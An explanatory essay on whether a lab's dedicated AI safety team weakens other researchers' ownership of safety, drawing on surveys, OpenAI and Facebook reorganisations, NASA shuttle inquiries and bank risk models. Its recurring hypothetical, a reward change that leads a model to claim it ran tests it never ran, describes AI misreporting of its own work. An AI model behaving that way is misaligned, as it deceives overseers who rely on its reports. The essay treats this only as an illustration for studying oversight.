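# Does a dedicated safety team weaken other researchers' ownership of safety?

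## What safety ownership is and how a specialist team could change it

Most technical staff at AI labs, the companies that build advanced AI models, are capability researchers. These are the researchers and engineers whose main job is to make the models more able. Many labs also have a dedicated safety team, a separate group whose main job is safety. Its members test models for dangerous abilities, study why models misbehave, and advise on whether a release can go ahead. This is an ordinary division of labour, but capability researchers who know that specialists are looking after safety may feel less responsible for it themselves, and may do less about it.

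How much that would matter depends partly on numbers, and safety staff are few. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column, Olson (2026) guessed that one transatlantic flight could carry everyone who works on making AI safe. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety workers among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. This figure is rough because the count doesn't define "safety job", and the average covers a range from about 200 people at OpenAI to two or three at xAI. Safety's share of computing power also appears small at one lab. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post of September 2026, Anthropic proposed that the public track how labs divide up their compute. Anthropic estimated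 that safety work took about 6% of its own AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

Capability researchers make most of the daily choices that shape a model, such as what data to train it on and whether to follow up an odd test result. Because there are many of them, a small change in how much care each one takes could outweigh what a few specialists add.

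### Noticing, acting and answering

Safety ownership means that a person treats the safety of their own work as their job. They look for problems, act on the ones they find, and answer for the result. For example, an engineer who owns the safety of a change to the reward in a training run would check a sample of outputs for faults such as the model now claiming to have run tests it never ran. If they found that fault, they would correct the reward, halt the run, or tell someone who could. If the model shipped with the fault, they would expect to have to explain why.

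A person can do one of these without the others. The engineer might spot the false reports, file a ticket with the safety team and think no more about it. The engineer has then noticed the problem but acted only by handing it over, and somebody else now answers for it. A safety team makes this partial ownership easy because it gives the engineer somewhere to send the ticket.

Occupational psychologists call something close to this psychological ownership. Chi, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Safety performance behaviors of hospital nurses*, describe it as a feeling of ownership over workplace safety that leads employees to take personal responsibility for maintaining and improving it. They surveyed 269 nurses in Quanzhou, China. Among nurses with equal safety motivation, those who scored one standard deviation higher on ownership scored, on average, about half a standard deviation higher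 on anticipating hazards (a coefficient of 0.537). The nurses answered only once, so the survey doesn't show whether ownership leads people to anticipate hazards or the reverse.

Chi and colleagues also separate safety compliance (following the rules) from safety participation (voluntary work such as suggesting a better procedure). The distinction matters at an AI lab because managers can require standard tests before a release but can't write a rule for pursuing a strange result that nobody foresaw. A researcher could therefore comply perfectly and still have little ownership.

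### Responsibility, accountability and authority

In everyday speech, "responsible" has several meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four of them: causing an event, holding a role with duties attached, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. Within moral responsibility, it separates being the author of an outcome from deserving blame or sanction for it.

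The terms responsibility, accountability and authority are the most useful for describing how a safety team affects ownership. Responsibility is the duty that comes with a role, such as making sure the data is clean. Accountability is having to explain an outcome to someone who can impose consequences. Authority is the stated power to make a given decision, such as stopping a training run. A lab can give these to different people without meaning to. For example, it might make the safety team responsible for preventing harm, leave the authority to stop a run with the head of the project, and hold neither accountable if the model does damage.

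Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, describe a version of this as the "many hands" problem. Engineers may see their job as the quality of one product and expect managers, liability officers or social responsibility staff to assess the wider harms. The social scientists and ethicists whom the company brings in to help may end up as advisers "without real say". Each side can then believe that the other is dealing with those harms. Schiff and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why companies so rarely put their principles into practice, but they did not measure how often it happens.

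Assigning everyone responsibility for safety would not by itself close the gap. Porter and colleagues propose that a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. As an example of conflicting duties, they describe an engineer who is ordered to deliver on time when that would mean delivering an unsafe product. A capability researcher is in much the same position if their manager says "you own safety" and then judges the year's work by launch dates.

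There is also some evidence that feelings of ownership go with feelings of control. Jafari Nodoushan, Halvani and colleagues (2023), in *Psychometric properties of the Persian version of Proactive-Safety Role Orientation questionnaire (PRO-SAFE)*, surveyed 252 employees of an Iranian steel complex about six attitudes to safety, including psychological ownership and perceived control, the belief that one can influence how the workplace handles safety. These two had the highest correlation of any pair in the study, at 0.792. Correlations between a person's answers on the same questionnaire tend to be high, and steelmaking is very different from AI research. Still, the result fits the suspicion that people seldom feel ownership of things they can't change.

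### Where a lab can put its safety specialists

A lab can organize safety work in four broad ways. It can set up a separate team under its own manager, which gives specialists some distance from launch deadlines, though they may hear of problems late. It can embed safety staff in the teams that build models, where they see the work every day and work under the same deadlines as everyone else. It can hire no specialists and make safety part of each researcher's job. Or it can mix these, perhaps with a central team that designs the tests and embedded staff who help model builders run them.

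Reporting lines can make it unclear whether a safety team is separate. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that OpenAI put safety and research under a single leader in July 2026. The safety teams kept their own interim head but now reported to an executive who also ran research, so whether to call them separate is partly a matter of taste. The following month, TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team and spread the work across existing teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team. Such cases are hard to classify by organisation chart, so studies would probably do better to record who holds which decision rights.

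### Crowding out, support and selection

Adding specialists can change what everyone else does in at least three ways. Critics worry about crowding out, in which the specialists' arrival causes other people to put less effort into safety. Builders may do less because others could also act, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. They may also feel free to relax because the lab has done a good deed by funding a safety team, which is a form of moral licensing. Or a manager may see the new team and move the builders' safety hours to other work. In that case, the builders care about safety as much as before but have less time for it, and they may be right to think the specialists do the job better.

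A safety team can also strengthen builders' ownership of safety by supporting their work. It can write a test that a builder runs in ten minutes instead of spending a week writing one, or tell a worried engineer within an hour whether a result is alarming. Builders then achieve more in each hour they spend on safety, and they may choose to spend more time on it.

It is less clear whether this kind of help also strengthens ownership. In *The Role of Organizational Support in Non-Technical Dimensions of Safety*, Galanti, Di Fiore and colleagues (2021) surveyed 174 employees of a multinational car company. They found that feeling supported by the employer to participate in safety was linked to feeling ownership of it only through voluntary safety work. Employees who felt supported did more of this work, and those who did more of it felt more ownership. If support leads to voluntary work, which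 then leads to ownership, a safety team would build ownership by helping researchers do a safety task, but not by doing it for them. However, a single survey can't establish that order, and people who already feel ownership would also volunteer more.

The nurses' data are harder to interpret. Chi and colleagues found that support from co-workers strengthened the link between a nurse's motivation and voluntary safety work, with no clear effect on rule-following. But nurses who reported more support also reported much less ownership (a correlation of −0.683). This could be a small case of crowding out, in which helpful colleagues make it easier for a nurse to take less responsibility. It could also mean that the support scale was reversed in the dataset, in which case the encouraging finding about motivation would reverse too. It would be a mistake to rely much on either result.

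Selection is the effect observers most easily miss. When a lab forms a safety team, the builders who cared most about safety are likely to apply to join it. The teams they leave will then look less safety-minded, even if nobody who stayed has changed. The loss can still be real, because the person who moved may have been the one who asked awkward questions at project meetings.

### Falling ownership and falling safety

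Whether a safety team reduces builders' ownership of safety is a separate question from whether it reduces the lab's total safety effort, but people who argue about safety teams often confuse the two. A team could make every builder care less about safety and still leave the lab safer.

Suppose 100 capability researchers each spend two hours a week on the safety of their own work, for a total of 200 hours. The lab then hires eight safety specialists who each work 40 hours a week, which adds 320 hours. The change in the total depends on how much the researchers cut back their own safety work and how much an hour of it is worth compared with a specialist's hour. The table gives all amounts in specialist hours per week.

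| Situation | Builder's hour worth the same | Builder's hour worth double |
|---|---|---|
| Before the team | 200 | 400 |
| Team added, builders cut nothing | 520 | 720 |
| Builders cut 1 hour each | 420 | 520 |
| Builders cut 1.6 hours each | 360 | 400 |
| Builders stop entirely | 320 | 320 |

If a builder's hour is worth the same as a specialist's, the team is a net gain even when builders stop entirely, because the lab gains 320 hours and loses 200. If a builder's hour is worth double, the gain is gone once each builder cuts 1.6 of their two hours, and any further cut leaves the lab worse off than before it hired the team. In general, if a builder's hour is worth *w* specialist hours and each builder cuts *c* hours, the team breaks even when 100 × *w* × *c* = 320. Since *c* can't exceed two, a lab where *w* is below 1.6 comes out ahead however much its builders cut.

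The result therefore depends heavily on *w*, which surely varies by task. A specialist's hour may be worth several of a builder's when the job is to design a test for deception, and close to nothing when the fault is in a data pipeline the specialist has never seen. The sum also assumes that one kind of hour can replace the other, but if only the builder can see a fault, no number of specialist hours will make up for the builder failing to look.

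Team size matters as well. Eight specialists to 100 builders is generous beside Olson's count. At 3.4% of the workforce there would be about 3.5 specialists per 100 other staff, or 141 hours a week, and the gain would vanish once builders cut 1.4 hours each, even with all hours worth the same. (Olson's base is whole companies, sales staff and lawyers included, so the ratio to researchers alone must be higher.)

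Support from the team changes the result only slightly. If a builder's hour is worth double and the team's tools make each remaining builder hour 50% more productive, the break-even cut rises from 1.6 hours to about 1.73. The rise is small because the builders are by then putting in so few hours that the tools have little to improve.

In the same lab, selection could make it look as if builders had cut their safety work. Suppose the eight specialists came from the 100 researchers and had been the keenest on safety, spending six hours a week each on it while the other 92 averaged 1.65. Once the eight move, the average among builders drops from 2 hours to 1.65, even though nobody has reduced their hours. A manager comparing the two averages would wrongly conclude that the team had reduced each builder's effort by about a sixth.

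### What data would measure ownership

Labs already hold much of the evidence in bug trackers, chat logs and code histories. Three measures follow fairly directly from the definition.

One measure of how often non-specialists notice safety problems is the number of problems they report per person. Their share of all reports is a worse measure because it will fall once specialists start filing their own, even if non-specialists report as many problems as before. A rise in the per-person rate doesn't necessarily mean that non-specialists are noticing more, since it may reflect a simpler reporting form or a worse model.

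Time to escalation is the delay between when someone first notices a problem and when they tell a person with the authority to act on it. The report is easy to find in the records, but the moment of noticing often isn't, because someone who notices a problem and keeps quiet leaves no record of it. A lab could get around this by planting a known fault in a test run and recording who reports it and how soon.

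Fixes that builders make without being asked come closest to the voluntary behaviour that Chi and colleagues call participation. A test that an engineer adds after worrying about an output would count, but a code change made in response to a safety team's ticket would not.

Answering for the result is harder to observe. One sign is who has to explain an incident afterwards. If a safety specialist always writes the account of what went wrong in a builder's system, the builder is probably not answering for it.

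Questionnaires can fill some of the gaps. The one that Jafari Nodoushan and colleagues translated has 24 statements, four for each attitude, which people rate from 1 to 5. Ownership scores correlated at 0.573 with rule-following and 0.566 with voluntary safety work, though the steelworkers rated their own behaviour, and people who want to look careful can choose their answers accordingly. Ownership also rose somewhat with age (a correlation of 0.25) and years in the job (0.18), so a fast-growing lab that hires many young researchers might see its average fall for reasons unrelated to its safety team. It would be sounder to survey the same people before and after the team arrives, leave out those who join it, and compare the rest with builders in a part of the company that the team does not yet serve.

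## The view that a safety team lets other researchers off

People who hold this view think that a dedicated safety team gives everyone else a reason to stop looking for problems. Even a careful capability researcher who hears that the lab has hired safety specialists can reasonably conclude that someone is handling safety. But the specialists may be badly placed to find the faults that the researcher would have found.

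### From a new team to a missed fault

An engineer might change the reward in a way that leads the model to claim it ran tests that it never ran. Before the lab had a safety team, the engineer would have read a sample of outputs, because nobody else was going to. Once the lab has set up a safety team and introduced it at a staff meeting, the engineer would assume that the team will check for such false claims, because that seems to be a safety team's job. Nobody has said so, and the engineer doesn't know which tests the team runs.

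The engineer therefore stops reading samples and spends the hour on work that nobody else will do. The safety team receives the model a week before release. By then, correcting the reward would mean repeating part of the training and delaying the launch. The team also doesn't know that the engineer changed the reward, so unlike the engineer, it has no particular reason to look for false claims about tests.

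The engineer's mistake is to overestimate how many faults the safety team catches. Skipping a check may be a sensible use of the engineer's time if the team catches nine in ten faults of this kind, but if it catches only two in ten, the engineer's check matters for the other eight. An engineer who knew what the team tested, and how well, could cut back on the right checks. The argument is strongest where engineers know little about the team's work and assume it is thorough.

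Whether a safety team helps also depends on how good it is compared with the builders. Suppose builders working alone catch 50 of every 100 faults, and a new safety team catches 20% of whatever they miss. If the builders carry on as before, the lab now catches 60. If they relax and catch only 30, the team finds 14 of the remaining 70, and the total falls to 44. The lab would be worse off than without the team whenever the builders caught fewer than 37.5.

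A team that caught half of whatever reached it could never leave the same lab worse off, even if the builders caught nothing at all. Critics therefore need to show more than that builders relax. They also need to show that the team catches a smaller share of faults than the builders used to, which is why they put so much weight on the team seeing the work late and knowing it less well. (The sum assumes that the team is equally good at finding every fault. If it mostly finds faults that builders would never have spotted, it is worth more to a lab whose builders keep looking, but it can't make up for what they miss once they stop.)

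### OpenAI's case for integration

OpenAI's leaders made part of this argument in 2026, when they put the company's safety teams under an executive who also ran research. Chief research officer Mark Chen said in a statement to Wired that it was important to integrate safety work with the development of new models. Chen wanted that work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, as Zeff reported in *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (2026). In the passage Zeff quoted from a July memo to staff, Chen instead emphasized coordination, writing that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before."

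Both reasons fit the complaint that specialists see the work too late. When a lab shortens the time between releases, a team that starts testing once the model is finished has less time to find a fault and less chance of getting anyone to fix it. TNW read Chen's case as an argument for involving safety staff in decisions from the start instead of giving them a final check before launch.

In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar reason for spreading the work of the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, across other groups. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which summarised a Financial Times report, Brockman said that the company's technical advances called for "more robust" safeguards and that the new structure would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development."

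In these remarks, both executives argued that specialists should start working with builders sooner. Neither said that researchers had been neglecting safety because a team existed to handle it. Earlier contact could help with specialists arriving late and knowing too little, but it wouldn't necessarily get builders to start looking for safety problems themselves again. An engineer might rely even more on a specialist who sits at the next desk.

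TNW's article on the Preparedness team came closer to the full argument. It suggested that a central risk team can become a place where staff file warnings that nobody acts on, and that the people who write the risk assessments are not the ones closest to the models. It added that many security organisations had moved specialists into engineering teams for this reason, but it named none.

The OpenAI executive who merged the teams may have had other motives. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public. TNW reported that OpenAI called the change streamlining, and that chief executive Sam Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. The reorganisation also came during a wider clear-out of senior commercial and technical staff. One source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described the departures as an overdue removal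 of underperforming leaders.

Chen's point about speed also supports two different plans, since faster releases are a good reason to involve safety staff earlier and a reason to want fewer people who can delay a launch. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* raised the possibility that the official explanation was cover for trimming safety procedures, but found no direct evidence. Because OpenAI's leaders would probably have talked about integration in either case, their statements are weak evidence that separate teams were doing harm.

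### What product managers and engineers told interviewers

The best direct evidence comes from product managers, who decide much of what goes into a product and when it ships. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States who used generative AI in their work or were building it into products. Some said they had taken no action on responsible AI because they believed other teams were dealing with it. One, called Peter in the paper, described the many teams and the bureaucracy that a product passes through before it reaches the market, and said, "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this".

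Peter's remark closely matches the engineer's inference. Peter is guessing that an approval exists, and doesn't report having seen one or asked for one. Smith and colleagues say only that "a portion" of interviewees thought this way, usually at larger and more specialised organisations. They suspect that product managers are especially prone to it because their job involves working with so many teams. Capability researchers might be less prone because they know their own part of a model in detail, but they are also further from the launch and may find it easier to assume that somebody checks later.

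The study could understate or overstate how common this attitude is. A large technology company circulated the invitation to its staff and partners, and interviewees then recommended others. Smith and colleagues, whose study Google funded, warn that this may have drawn in people with an unusual interest in responsible AI. If so, the attitude is probably more common among product managers in general than in the sample. But some interviewees may have said "I thought another team had it covered" to excuse a check they never made, and the researchers did not watch anyone at work.

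Smith and colleagues also surveyed 303 people in product roles, about half of them product managers. The survey can't tell us how common Peter's belief is, because the list of obstacles that respondents could tick did not include "another team is handling it". The nearest option was a lack of clarity about expectations or about relevance to one's own role, which 17% chose. Far more people, 77%, said it was unclear what responsibility looks like. (Another 27% ticked "none", so at least a few people must have ticked both.)

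One result from the survey is slight evidence against the view. Respondents whose firms had a policy on generative AI reported more responsible practices of every kind, even after the researchers adjusted for firm size and industry. The difference was largest for adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The odds that a respondent had done it were about 14 times as high where the firm had a policy. Formal safety arrangements therefore went together with more safety work by product staff. However, a policy is not a team, and Smith and colleagues did not compare firms with and without a dedicated team.

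There is less evidence about whether specialists know the work less well. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, approached 37 people who work on complex systems and interviewed eight of them for half an hour each. One systems engineer was frustrated that other engineers might not share all the details with a safety team because they thought its members weren't "technical enough". If that is common, specialists know less partly because builders don't tell them everything, and the problem would get worse as builders came to respect the team less.

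The same interviews suggest why a late review is hard to do well. Martelaro and colleagues heard that hazard analysts may not understand how the algorithms work inside, and so struggle to trace a problem to its source. One interviewee said that the work never ends, because reviewers have to start again as soon as they finish. Another tried their own new method of analysis at a company, which liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for the team's timetable. These accounts come from a handful of people, most of whom the researchers found through personal contacts, so they don't show how widespread the difficulty is.

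The testimony from inside a leading lab is even weaker. In April 2025, one unnamed former OpenAI employee wrote to the newsletter Obsolete that details of safety procedures had been "very siloed" even for people who worked there. The employee could never really tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it. But the employee did not mention feeling excused from safety. Someone with so little information might assume that a colleague was handling safety, or might worry more. A separate team may not have caused the siloing, either, because a spokesperson told Obsolete at the time that OpenAI had already distributed its preparedness work across several teams.

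### Whether the same people would have looked without a team

None of these interview studies compares people who work alongside a safety team with similar people who don't. Larger firms are more likely to have specialists, but they also tend to have longer approval chains and narrower jobs. Peter complained about the number of teams and the bureaucracy, and might have trusted the lawyers just as readily as a responsible AI team.

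Incentives could produce the same inaction. Another of Smith and colleagues' interviewees, Jae, said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". A manager rewarded this way has a reason to skip safety work whether or not a specialist team exists, and may mention the team only as a convenient excuse. If so, a firm that abolished the team would lose the specialists' checks without removing the reason for neglect. Similarly, Smith and colleagues expect that if firms give the duty to product teams, confusion over who is accountable will continue unless they also define people's roles clearly and reward them for the work.

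People also pass responsibility upwards. Smith and colleagues review earlier studies in which engineers and designers treated product managers as the ones who decide ethical questions. The product managers they interviewed thought those decisions belonged to more senior management, and saw themselves as upholding standards that others had set. Each group can defer to the one above it even if the company has no safety team.

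This is the problem of many hands again, and a safety team may make it worse by involving another group. But Schiff and colleagues want the people involved to settle who is accountable through "a concrete division of labor", and a safety team with a clearly stated job could be part of that. There is also some support for sharing the duty. Smith and colleagues cite a 2022 study of German start-ups by Sloane and Zakrzewski, who found that ethical practices succeeded where people saw them as both an individual and a collective responsibility. Those firms already had a habit of making decisions as a group, which many AI labs may lack.

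Builders may therefore relax either because the safety team's job is vague and they overestimate the team, or simply because a team exists. A lab could find out which fairly easily by giving its staff a list of what the team tests, what it doesn't test, and how often it has missed planted faults. Builders who had overestimated the team should then go back to checking whatever the list leaves uncovered, but the list should make little difference if the team's existence is what makes them relax.

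## The view that without its own team safety belongs to nobody

Defenders of dedicated safety teams doubt that most builders were checking carefully before a safety team arrived. They think few engineers read samples every week, because most engineers with a deadline would never have started. If so, a team displaces very little work, and closing it leaves the work undone even if managers tell everyone to take responsibility for safety.

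### Why shared work loses to deadlines

Suppose a lab without a safety team asks every researcher to look out for models that falsely report having run tests. Each researcher also has a model to finish by Friday, and their manager will know at once who is responsible if it's late. Skipping the safety check usually has no consequences, because most models don't have this problem. When one does, the harm may appear months later in a product that dozens of people worked on. Even a conscientious researcher may keep putting the check off.

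Some safety work wouldn't get done even if nobody put it off. An automatic test for false claims might take 40 hours to write and save each of 100 researchers one hour of reading samples. The lab would gain 60 hours, but the researcher who wrote the test would lose 39. A specialist whose job is to write such tests has no reason to avoid writing one.

Builders also find it hard to deliver unwelcome findings. A researcher who reports a serious fault the week before a launch is asking their manager to miss a target, and that manager may decide whether the researcher gets promoted. A safety specialist with a different manager and a separate budget risks less, so defenders of safety teams usually want those teams to have their own staff, money and reporting line.

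In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) review research on what sociologists call "decoupling", in which an organisation announces a new goal but its workers carry on with their old routines. They expected decoupling to be more likely where a goal is "everyone's responsibility but no one's primary responsibility", because managers also have production quotas and financial targets to meet.

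### When companies close the team

Companies sometimes close a safety team and say that its work is now everyone's responsibility. The technology journalist Casey Newton described this pattern in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), and said it had occurred at Meta, Google and Twitter. In his account, a company hires idealistic people to build safeguards and gives their work priority for a while. Executives then lose enthusiasm, commercial pressure takes over, and the team gradually loses its funding. Some of its members complain in public, and the company dissolves the team in a reorganisation. Newton thought that this pattern had reached the AI industry in 2024, at OpenAI.

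Newton didn't quote any of these announcements. Journalists are also more likely to hear about teams that break up in anger than about teams that merge quietly and keep working. But if the pattern is at all common, such announcements, including OpenAI's talk of integration in 2026, are weak evidence of a company's motives.

Facebook (now Meta) is one of the clearest examples of a company breaking up such a team. Its Civic Integrity unit monitored misuse of the platform around elections. In early December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, the company dispersed the unit's roughly 300 people across other teams, according to internal memos reported in *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions* (Heath, 2020). Supporters of Donald Trump were then organising on Facebook under the slogan "Stop the Steal" to dispute the result, and on 6 January 2021 a crowd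 of Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol. According to Fortune (2021), Facebook's own analysis later concluded that an early focus on individual rule-breaking had made the company "miss the harm in the broader network."

Facebook made other changes at about the time of the breakup. Fortune also reported that the company had dismantled many of its election safeguards by mid-December, though it kept some measures, including an election war room, until after the inauguration. Removing the safeguards could have caused that failure even if the unit had stayed together. The "early" focus on individual violations may also date from November, when the unit still existed. Facebook defended its record in a statement quoted by Michigan Public (2021), saying that after the violence it had removed posts containing the phrase "stop the steal" and suspended Trump.

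Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) quotes him as saying that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and "struggling for compute." OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing resources. It dissolved the team almost as soon as Leike and the other leader, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had left.

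Salib, a law professor, argued that the best explanation was that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. Both leaders had the skills to move to well-paid work on making models more capable, so they were unlikely to have complained only to protect their jobs in an obsolete department. That is a fair point, but it doesn't rule out a dispute over strategy or trust between people who all took the risk seriously.

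Leike's statement is awkward for both sides of the argument about safety teams. Superalignment had a famous leader and a public promise of resources, yet Leike said it couldn't get enough compute. Defenders of safety teams can answer that the team needed a budget it controlled rather than a promise. But Leike also said that the company's safety culture had weakened, and this happened while the team existed. Someone who believes that safety teams make other researchers feel less responsible for safety could cite this as evidence. Leike blamed the pull of new products, and didn't say whether Superalignment's presence had made capability researchers less careful.

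Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of future, more general AI remained at the company. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up", but said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. He had left in April, before many of the others, so his count presumably relied partly on what former colleagues said.

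Many of the people who make this case publicly used to do safety work, including Leike, Kokotajlo, and Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower and former Civic Integrity product manager. They knew better than most outsiders what work their employers had dropped. But they were less well placed to know whether engineers on other teams had begun to do more checking, and people tend to think their own work was important. Capability researchers who thought a reorganisation had gone well would have little reason to say so publicly.

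### Diversity staff at 708 workplaces

Better evidence comes from efforts to get more women and black people into management, where employers have tried both approaches for decades. Some have made particular people responsible for the goal, while others have tried to change how all their managers think. Kalev and colleagues compared these approaches at 708 private US workplaces between 1971 and 2002. They asked personnel managers which of seven programmes each workplace had adopted and when, then matched the answers to the annual staffing reports that employers file with the federal government.

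For each programme, they estimated the change in the odds that a manager belonged to a given group. These odds are the share of managers in the group divided by the share outside it. They compared each workplace with itself over time, so lasting differences between employers couldn't explain the results, and they adjusted for nationwide changes from year to year.

| Programme | Approach | White women | Black women | Black men |
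|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | Assign responsibility | +9% | no clear change | +4% |
| Diversity committee | Assign responsibility | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | Assign responsibility | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training | Reduce managers' bias | no clear change | −7% | no clear change |
| Rating managers on diversity | Reduce managers' bias | +6% | no clear change | −8% |
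| Networking | Reduce isolation | +8% | no clear change | −9% |
| Mentoring | Reduce isolation | no clear change | +24% | no clear change |

Only committees and full-time staff raised the odds for all three groups, but the changes were small in absolute terms. At the average workplace that appointed full-time staff, the estimated share of managers who were white women rose from 15.7% to 17.1%, and the share who were black men rose from 2.1% to 2.4%.

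Training also worked somewhat better where somebody was responsible for diversity. Its effect on the odds for white women was about 14% more favourable at workplaces with a plan, a committee or dedicated staff, but there was no clear difference for black women or black men. The gap was wider between employers with federal contracts, who typically have to put someone in charge of compliance, and employers without them. After training, the odds for white women rose about 11% at the contractors and fell about 9% elsewhere. However, the contractors also faced government compliance reviews, which may have led their managers to take the training more seriously.

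Employers decided when to start a programme. A new chief executive might appoint diversity staff and promote more women in the same year, and the increase would be wrongly attributed to the staff. Kalev and colleagues tested for hidden events two and three years before each programme began, and repeated the analysis using only workplaces that adopted the programme at some point. Their results barely changed, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it.

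More importantly, the study measured who became a manager but not how responsible other managers felt. A diversity officer could rewrite the promotion rules and get better results even if every other manager had lost interest. Kalev and colleagues' study is therefore good evidence that assigning responsibility can improve results, but it doesn't show how doing so affects everyone else's ownership. It is also much easier to see whether a company has promoted more women than whether a safety team has prevented a failure, so a lab may find it harder to tell whether its specialists are succeeding.

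The results for committees count against the view that only a dedicated team will do. Committees had larger estimated effects than full-time staff for white women and black women, and about the same effect for black men, even though they draw their members from different departments and need no additional staff. Kalev and colleagues suggest that committees may work by getting people across the organisation to take responsibility for the goal. If so, a lab needs to make named people clearly responsible for safety, but some of them could be capability researchers.

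### NASA's safety staff and their independence

Two investigations into lost space shuttles bear more directly on whether safety specialists need independence. NASA had safety staff when each shuttle was lost, but they depended on the people whose work they were supposed to check.

A failed seal in a booster rocket caused the shuttle Challenger to break apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to a teleconference about the launch the evening before. At NASA's Marshall centre, which was responsible for the boosters, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw shuttle hardware development. Marshall's safety workforce also shrank as the number of flights rose, apparently because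 managers thought "routine" flights needed less checking.

NASA's own records showed a problem with the seals in this type of joint only once in the first nine shuttle flights, but leaks or erosion on more than half of the next 16. Nobody analysed the trend. The Commission concluded that the accident might have been avoided if the safety programme had worked properly.

Independence alone might not have been enough, because some of the mistakes were the specialists' own. Marshall's head of quality told the Commission that the staff had the data on the seals but hadn't put it together. In 1983, the safety director at Johnson, another centre, had proposed the rule change that meant centres such as Marshall no longer had to report flight safety problems to the shuttle programme's managers. The director later said the change was meant to streamline reporting. A shortage of staff could explain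 why they missed the trend in the seal data, but a more independent safety director could still have made the same bad proposal.

After the accident, NASA set up a headquarters safety office, but much of the agency's safety staff still depended on the programmes for money. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth because foam had damaged it during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a system in which programmes bought safety services from NASA's centres, so managers paid the people who checked their work. One official held four roles at once and had to give an independent assessment of their own activities.

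On paper, responsibility for safety was widely shared at NASA. Its policy made programme and project managers responsible, and its early briefings to the Board described a workplace where any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of trouble. The Board found that this description "did not reflect reality". Engineers assessing the foam strike had the right expertise and tried to push back, but managers saw no need for pictures of the damage. The engineers had little direct connection to the group running the mission, and the programme's safety staff did not speak up for them. The engineers had noticed a possible danger and tried to act on it, which is much of what safety ownership requires, but they lacked the authority to get an answer.

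The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also examined organisations that it thought managed similar dangers well. One was the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks US Air Force launches and faces no schedule or cost pressure. The Board credited these checks with helping to keep the rockets' failure rate to 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial rockets, but the rockets and their customers may have differed in other ways.

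Naval Reactors, which runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its record only partly supports the case for a dedicated safety team. The technical authority that sets its engineering requirements and decides on exceptions also makes its safety decisions, while separate managers handle cost and schedule. The programme also trains its staff heavily and encourages dissent, and the Board chose it because of its good record, so nobody can say how much of its success comes from the structure. An AI lab that copied it would let researchers who understand a training run set the run's safety requirements and refuse exceptions, and would have them report to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date.

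## The view that builders own the risk and specialists check it, and its record in banks

Many risk managers think a lab can employ safety specialists and still hold its builders responsible for safety. In their view, whoever creates a risk owns it, so an engineer who changes a reward in a training run answers for what the change does to the model. Specialists offer expertise and question the engineer's judgement, and auditors check the work of both. Many banks have divided risk work this way for about two decades, long enough to ask whether front-line staff still act as if they own the risk.

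### How the three lines model divides the work

Practitioners call this arrangement the three lines model, or the "three lines of defence". Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, explains the version that the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, issued in 2020. The first line is the people who make and sell the product and manage its risks as part of their job. The second line is specialists, such as risk managers and the compliance staff who check that the firm follows laws and rules. They help the first line and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, whose employees work independently of management and assess whether everyone else is managing risk properly. The auditors report to the board of directors, because outside directors work part-time and would otherwise depend on what executives tell them.

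At an AI lab, the researcher leading a project would have to make sure somebody read samples of the model's outputs after the reward was changed. A specialist might supply a test for false claims, ask how many samples the team had read, and object if it had read too few. Some months later, an auditor would pick several training runs and check whether anyone had read the samples and, if not, whether the specialist had objected. If the checks were written down but not carried out, the auditor would tell the board. The project leader would still have to explain a missed fault, however many specialists had been involved.

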